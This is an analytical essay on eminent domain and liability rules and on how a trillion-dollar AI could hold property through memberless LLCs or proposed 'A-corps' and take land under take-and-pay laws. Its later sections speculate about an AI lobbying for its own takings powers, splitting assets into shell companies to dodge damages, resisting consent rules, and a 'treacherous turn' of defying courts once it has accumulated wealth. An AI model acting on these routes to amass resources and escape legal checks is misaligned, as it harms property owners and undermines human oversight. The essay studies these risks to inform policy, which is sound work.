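India's 2013 law combines compensation with consent. Before the government can take land for a private company, at least 80% of the affected families must agree, according to the text from Commercial Law Publishers. For public-private partnerships, the threshold is 70%. A few holdouts can't block the project, but the company must satisfy most of the people it would displace.

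In the earlier example of a town with 1,000 houses, the owners' reservation prices run evenly from $300,000 to $700,000, and an award at the market price of $300,000 leaves them $200 million worse off altogether. If 800 owners must agree before the taker can force the rest to sell, and they agree only when they get at least their reservation prices, the taker has to offer $620,000. Paying everyone that amount would cost $620 million. The 200 owners who would have refused, who are the most attached to their homes, would lose an average of $40,000 each, or $8 million in total. A trillionaire could still get the whole town, but most of its residents would have accepted his offer.

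A cap on the number of houses a person can take restrains rich and poor takers alike. In the same town, a taker who could take every house saved $400 million compared with buying them at a single price, while one who could take only 100 houses saved $4 million. A limit of 100 houses would therefore remove 99% of the advantage. Officials would have to count takings by relatives and by companies under the same control toward the limit, and reservoirs and railways would need exceptions.

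Where the law forbids a taking altogether, a court can issue an injunction ordering the taker to stop, and can jail people who disobey it. Jail takes away time rather than money, but a court can't jail a company, and a rich person can have employees or contractors do the forbidden thing for him, so prosecutors have to prove who told them to do it.

A court can often stop someone from taking land by refusing to transfer ownership. Pollution is harder to prevent because a factory can start releasing smoke without any such transfer, and by the time a court acts, the neighbours may have only a claim for money.

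## What could an AI with enormous wealth do under take-and-pay rules?

An AI could use a take-and-pay rule on behalf of a rich person, or it could control the wealth itself. Acting for someone else changes little in law. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues, about access to websites, that an authorised delegate needs no entitlement of its own because it only exercises one that its principal already has. By the same reasoning, a billionaire who can't condemn a house can't condemn it through an AI either. If the law does let him take it, he is still the taker when an AI acts for him. He owes the award, and a court can jail him if he defies an injunction.

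When an AI controls the assets itself, there may be nobody in that position. The law makes such control difficult to arrange, but perhaps not impossible.

### How an AI could hold property

American law requires human beings at the top of every chain of ownership, according to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026). An AI therefore can't register a farm in its own name. It might control a company that owns the farm, but an ordinary corporation must have human directors.

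The limited liability company, or LLC, has looser rules. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued for more than a decade that software could run one with nobody behind it. The method has three steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, as the law calls an LLC's owners.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which requires it to do whatever the software decides.
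3. She withdraws and leaves the company with no members.

The company owns the farm and the software owns nothing, but the software decides what the company does with the farm. Bayern (2014) adds in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a person's bank account. Bayern (2016) writes in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that software could in this way imitate many of the rights that people have in private law.

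The last step is doubtful. Under a model statute for LLCs, a company dissolves once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Fagan explains that the operating agreement may be able to override this rule, because it isn't among the grounds for dissolution that the statute says an agreement can't change. New York allows 180 days, or any other period the agreement sets. Even so, he says it's uncertain whether a company without members is lawful after the grace period, and he thinks existing law probably prohibits companies without human managers.

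Bayern (2019) is more confident, arguing that one permissive jurisdiction is enough because, under the *internal affairs doctrine*, courts elsewhere generally accept how a company's home jurisdiction lets it organise itself. He also questions whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. If it doesn't, a rich AI wouldn't need a company with no members. One with a single human owner who doesn't interfere would serve almost as well, though the owner or her heirs could later decide to interfere.

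Idaho moved to deny AI any legal standing in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the enacted laws stop public bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. These laws may not affect Bayern's arrangement, in which the company is the legal person.

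An Ohio bill would go further: an AI could not own property, hold a leadership position in a business or bear liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Its sponsor told News From The States that he wants courts to hold the human responsible, not "some machine that somebody hid behind". Fox News describes a similar bill in Missouri. Even if neither bill passes, the internal affairs doctrine only helps a company to exist, and a government would still have to give the company the power to condemn land.

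Other lawyers want AIs to control property openly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each act would carry a secure digital certificate, so anyone it harmed could trace the act to the company and its owners. The owners would usually risk only what they had invested. The proposal rests on the view that people can't supervise every decision an AI makes, so the law also needs something the AI itself can lose.

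Fagan prefers to treat the AI as property. If people can trace it to a creator, the creator should own it and what it earns, much as the owner of a cow owns the calf. If they can't, it should belong to whoever first gains control of it, and governments could offer bounties to encourage the search. Under these rules, someone could capture an ownerless AI and take its $1 trillion. The AI would have trouble using eminent domain while it stayed hidden, because a court needs a named party that can pay the award.

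### More claims and cheaper lawsuits

Suppose an AI controls great wealth through a company that has a legal power to take. A rich person who hired enough people could already do much of what the AI could do. The clearest difference is the number of disputes the AI could handle at once.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of AI agents someone can run as a separate advantage from the quality of each agent. It compares running many agents to directing a workforce rather than to using a better tool. A taker with thousands of agents could value every farm in a state, write to all the owners and prepare a lawsuit against each one who refused. Identical agents tend to duplicate one another's work, though, which limits the advantage. Courts also have a limited number of judges, so ten thousand lawsuits might mostly produce a long queue. That delay can still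 hurt an owner who can't sell or rebuild until the court reaches her case.

Engert and Hofmann's model of bargaining shows that cheaper lawsuits could hurt owners more. In the earlier example, the court awarded exactly what the property was worth to its owner, a trial cost each side $100,000, and a taker eager enough to go to court offered $100,000. Under these assumptions, an eager taker's best offer always equals its own trial cost, because it saves that amount if the owner accepts. The table shows what happens as AI makes trials cheaper.

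| Taker's trial cost | Owner's trial cost | Taker's offer | Owners accept if the property is worth less to them than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

If an owner's property is worth $100,000 to her, she gets $100,000 when trials are expensive for both sides. When only the taker's trial is cheap, she accepts $10,000, because a trial would cost her the entire award. When both sides have cheap lawyers, she refuses that offer and ends up with $90,000. Cheaper trials also make the threat worthwhile for takers with less to gain, whom legal costs used to discourage.

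The result depends on whether owners get the same technology. Pattison and colleagues expect AI agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers and brokers, and to help them organise around shared complaints. That could let the owners of ten similar houses fight their cases together. Sharp and colleagues think basic agents may become widely available while the best agents, and agents in large numbers, remain expensive.

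### Patience and prison

An AI might also wait longer than a person would. If an owner refuses to sell, it could ask again every year, and later ask her children. Companies can already do this, since they have no natural lifespan either.

A patient taker may pay more for the same property. Suppose a piece of land would bring in $20,000 a year forever. A taker who discounts future income at 5% a year values the land at $400,000, and one who discounts it at 2% values it at $1 million. But an AI that can earn 5% elsewhere should still use 5%, however patient it is. Its patience matters only once it runs out of better investments, which is more likely for an AI with $1 trillion than for one with $1 million.

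Theft carries a penalty beyond compensation so that thieves can't simply pay for what they take. That extra penalty is harder to impose on an AI, because nobody can imprison it. Lawful takings don't raise this problem, since they carry no prison sentence. If a person ordered an AI to steal, prosecutors could still charge that person, but Arbel and colleagues worry about cases in which nobody gave the order. They compare punishing only the humans behind an AI to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by one of its employees, but not the employee.

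### An AI that never has enough, and one that nearly does

The effect of wealth on an AI's behaviour depends on its goal. Suppose an AI wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible, and every dollar buys the same number of digits. Economists would call this goal *linear* in resources. However rich the AI is, it takes a house only if doing so saves more than the compensation it must pay, just as a firm that wants only profit would. Even with $1 trillion, it would not pay $400,000 to take a house if taking it saved only $390,000.

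A linear AI is dangerous because, unlike someone looking for a place to live, it has no reason to stop after taking a few houses. Suppose a million houses would each save it $450,000, and the award for each is $400,000. It takes them all for $400 billion and gains $50 billion. If each house was worth $500,000 to its owner, the owners lose $100 billion after compensation.

The gains also pay for more takings. If the AI pays $400,000 for each house, recovers $450,000 within a year and reinvests it, its fortune grows by 12.5% a year, and after six years it can take twice as many houses. It would leave the houses alone if it could earn more than 12.5% elsewhere, but an accurate award protects owners more reliably. If the award were $500,000 a house, this AI would take none of them, and the court could set that award without knowing how rich the AI is.

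Suppose an AI's goal is to keep one telescope running under a dark sky. It has $1 trillion, but the telescope will never need more than $10 billion, so the other $990 billion is idle. A neighbour's porch light spoils one picture in a million. Taking her house would improve the pictures very slightly and use no money the AI needs, so it would pay $400 million as readily as $400,000. Under the logarithmic assumption used earlier, even a trillionaire has to value a house above some tiny threshold before he will pay for it, but this AI has no such threshold until it has spent the idle money.

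Such an AI would probably take fewer things. It might want every house near the mountain, but it would have no use for one in the next state. But if it tries to make the telescope's survival as certain as possible, it can always reduce the risk a little more by taking land for a second power line or a wider firebreak. It would then keep finding more property to take, and the price would not deter it.

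| Goal | Does more wealth raise the award it will pay? | How much it takes | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of something without limit | No | Everything worth more to it than the award | Accurate awards |
| A fixed goal it has nearly reached | Yes, up to all its idle money | Only what affects the goal, unless it keeps reducing small risks | Limits that money can't lift |

The nearly satisfied AI is also easier to persuade to ask before taking. It loses almost nothing by offering the neighbour $50 million for her house, so a rule requiring her consent would interfere with its goal only if she refused every price. The linear AI has a reason to resist such a rule, because paying each of a million owners $500,000 or more would turn its $50 billion gain into a loss.

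Real AIs may fit neither description. Arbel and colleagues think an AI's goals come from a mixture of its training data, its training rewards, its operator's instructions and the user's request, which can conflict. They expect that no human will know a particular AI's goals precisely. A court that had to base an award on those goals would then be guessing.

### A hypothetical trillion dollars of farmland

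To estimate roughly how much difference a general right to take and pay could make, suppose an AI with $1 trillion could take any American farm for $6,000 an acre, the approximate price of farmland in Mason County, Kentucky. No such right exists, and no AI is known to have that much money. Farmland prices vary widely across the country, and at twice the price the AI could take half as many acres.

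| How the AI gets the land | Price per acre | Land for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Taking at market value | $6,000 | 167 million acres |
| Taking at 125% of market value | $7,500 | 133 million acres |
| Taking at four times market value | $24,000 | 42 million acres |
| Buying at the prices offered to the Kentucky family | $48,000 to $60,000 | 17 to 21 million acres |

By paying market value, the AI could take an area about the size of Texas. If the land was worth an average of $7,500 an acre to its owners, they would lose a total of $250 billion after compensation.

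The last row probably overstates what buying would cost. The company in Kentucky wanted a particular site, and many farmers elsewhere would sell for much less than $48,000 an acre. The calculation also treats the award as fixed, though courts might raise it as farmland became scarce.

The AI might want much less than these figures show it could afford. The telescope AI has no use for most of Texas. The pi AI would take an acre only if it could get more than $6,000 worth of computing from it, which is plausible beside a large power station but much less so on a remote pasture.

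Under today's narrower routes, the AI could take far less land, because it would run out of approved projects long before it ran out of money. Suppose it controls a power company that has permission to condemn land for its lines. A strip 100 feet wide covers about 12 acres per mile. A line as long as the proposed Piedmont line in Maryland, about 67 miles, would need about 810 acres. At $6,000 an acre, that land would cost less than $5 million. To spend the whole $1 trillion this way, the company would need nearly 14 million miles of line, enough to circle the Earth more than 500 times.

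Forced sales of family land need less official approval. The speculator in the earlier example spent $105,000 to get co-owned land worth $200,000. With $1 billion, an AI could do the same to about 9,500 families, if it could find that many with a relative willing to sell a share. Finding them means searching old land records, which is slow work for a person but might be cheap to do with software. The plan needs only a modest fortune, so the AI's main advantage would be cheap labour. It would fail in states that have adopted the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act.

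The AI could also buy control of companies that own farmland and squeeze out the minority shareholders, but the majority would have to sell willingly first. For most farms, it would have to make an offer like any other buyer, and the owner could refuse.

### Does an AI obey the law when it takes and pays?

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and others, discusses one proposed safeguard, which is to design AI agents to obey human laws. Obedience alone would not help an owner facing eminent domain, because the taking is legal. A law-abiding AI in charge of Georgia Power could have sent the Browns the same letter and gone to court if they refused.

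The answer is less obvious when the owner gets money only after the event. In the earlier example, a haulage company drags a load across a field after the owner has refused permission. An AI in the company's position could treat the law of trespass as an order to stay off the field, or as a choice between staying off and paying damages. In the second case, it would cross whenever the shortcut saved more than the damages cost. Someone who designs an AI to obey the law therefore has to decide whether it may trespass if it pays the damages.

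| What the AI does | Does paying make it lawful? |
|---|---|
| Condemns land under a valid legal power | Yes |
| Pollutes after a court has awarded damages and refused an injunction | Mostly, within whatever limits the court has set |
| Crosses a field after the owner has refused permission | No, even if damages are the only penalty |
| Copies pirated books and later settles | No, although the settlement ends the claims it covers |

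It seems sensible to design an AI to treat payment as permission only when the law grants permission at that price. Such an AI would stay off other people's fields and buy its books, rather than take what it wanted and pay damages later. This would prevent a rich AI from creating its own liability rules, as Calabresi and Melamed feared thieves would do. It would not prevent any taking that a legislature has authorised.

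A law-abiding AI could also try to get more takings authorised. Lobbying is legal, and Sharp and colleagues warn that rich actors could use large numbers of agents to run influence campaigns or overwhelm public consultations. Existing law would not stop the AI from lobbying about its own powers, but a designer could forbid it.

### Treating damages as a cost

Arbel and colleagues argue that liability can deter AIs even if they don't respect the law for its own sake, because almost any goal requires resources, especially *compute*, the processing power an AI needs to run. An A-corp that injures someone has to pay damages, which leaves it with less to spend on its goal, so the AIs that run it have a reason to take precautions. To persuade doubters, Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models choose differently as the legal payoffs change. This suggests that current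 models can respond to incentives, though the models in the simulation have no real wealth to lose.

An AI that responds precisely to damages will take property whenever the damages are less than its gain. If courts award owners less than they lose, a precise and tireless AI will find every house that the low award makes profitable to take. Human takers miss some of these opportunities, and a few are too embarrassed to use them.

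The threat of losing money works on the linear AI however rich it is. A $1 million judgment costs it $1 million worth of digits, whether it started with $2 million or $1 trillion. The threat has less force against the telescope AI, which could lose $989 billion and still have all it needs. Arbel and colleagues argue that badly run A-corps will waste their resources and die out, but if the telescope AI wasted $1 billion a year and earned nothing, its idle money would last 990 years.

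They count legal permissions and access to compute as resources, which suggests a better approach. A court could cancel an A-corp's certificate, after which the law would no longer recognise anything done on its behalf. Cancellation would stop the telescope AI as completely as a poor one. But it works like an injunction rather than a price, so it supports the view that very rich takers need limits they can't pay to remove. It also works only if banks, land registries and sellers of compute refuse to deal with an AI that has no certificate, which is why the proposal would eventually require them to check.

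A rich AI might also avoid paying damages, as a rich person can, by putting each project in a separate company with few assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each new company costs money, and that splitting up a business makes it harder to run. Those burdens are serious for a small firm but trivial for an AI with $1 trillion. Courts can sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, particularly if the owners left it with too little money, and the proposal would depend heavily on courts' willingness to do this.

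The A-corp's human owners might restrain it more effectively than damages would. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked how the AIs were spending the money could pay herself the assets as dividends and close the company. The wealth would then belong to a person again, which would raise the same problems as other very rich human takers.

Taxes could also reduce the idle money. Arbel and colleagues suggest that taxing AIs may waste less than taxing people, since an AI may have no leisure to choose over work. If so, this strengthens Kaplow and Shavell's case for redistributing through taxes instead of awards. But a tax would have to take almost 99% of the telescope AI's fortune before paying an ordinary award meant giving up anything the AI needed.

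### Objections from sceptics

Under present law, an AI has no general right to take property, so even one with $1 trillion is only a buyer. Ida Huddleston could refuse its offer, as she refused the company's in Kentucky. This is the best reason not to worry much about AI takers today. It is weaker where the AI can influence someone who does have the power to take property, as Pfizer's plans influenced New London. A city that wanted the AI's investment might condemn land for the AI, in states that still allow this.

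Legislatures could also close the existing routes for taking property, as South Dakota did for carbon pipelines. The personhood laws show that politicians are willing to act against AI before much has gone wrong. But those laws define what an AI is, while owners need rules about who can take their property. A ban on AIs owning property could miss a company that a human owns on paper but an AI controls. Limiting everyone's power to take would be simpler, though a limit that stopped a rich AI might also stop a useful power line.

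Liability rules matter for an AI that is rich enough not to mind paying but still depends on courts, banks and the officials who register land. Such an AI could do a great deal of damage while obeying every court order. Another objection is that an AI powerful enough to be really dangerous would ignore the courts and take what it wanted without paying, in which case the size of the award would not matter.

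Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI with a lawful way to gather resources has less to gain from rebelling, so some people might see a right to take and pay as a safety measure. An owner who loses her house is better off with $400,000 than with nothing. But a right to buy from willing sellers also gives an AI a lawful way to gather resources, and it doesn't let the AI take anyone's home against her will.

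An AI might also use wealth it acquired lawfully to defy the courts later. Arbel and colleagues consider this possibility, which AI safety researchers call a "treacherous turn". They answer that an A-corp's assets can be legally monitored and confiscated, and that other A-corps would help stop a rebel because they profit from trade and order. This answer is more convincing if many A-corps have similar amounts of money than if one has most of it.
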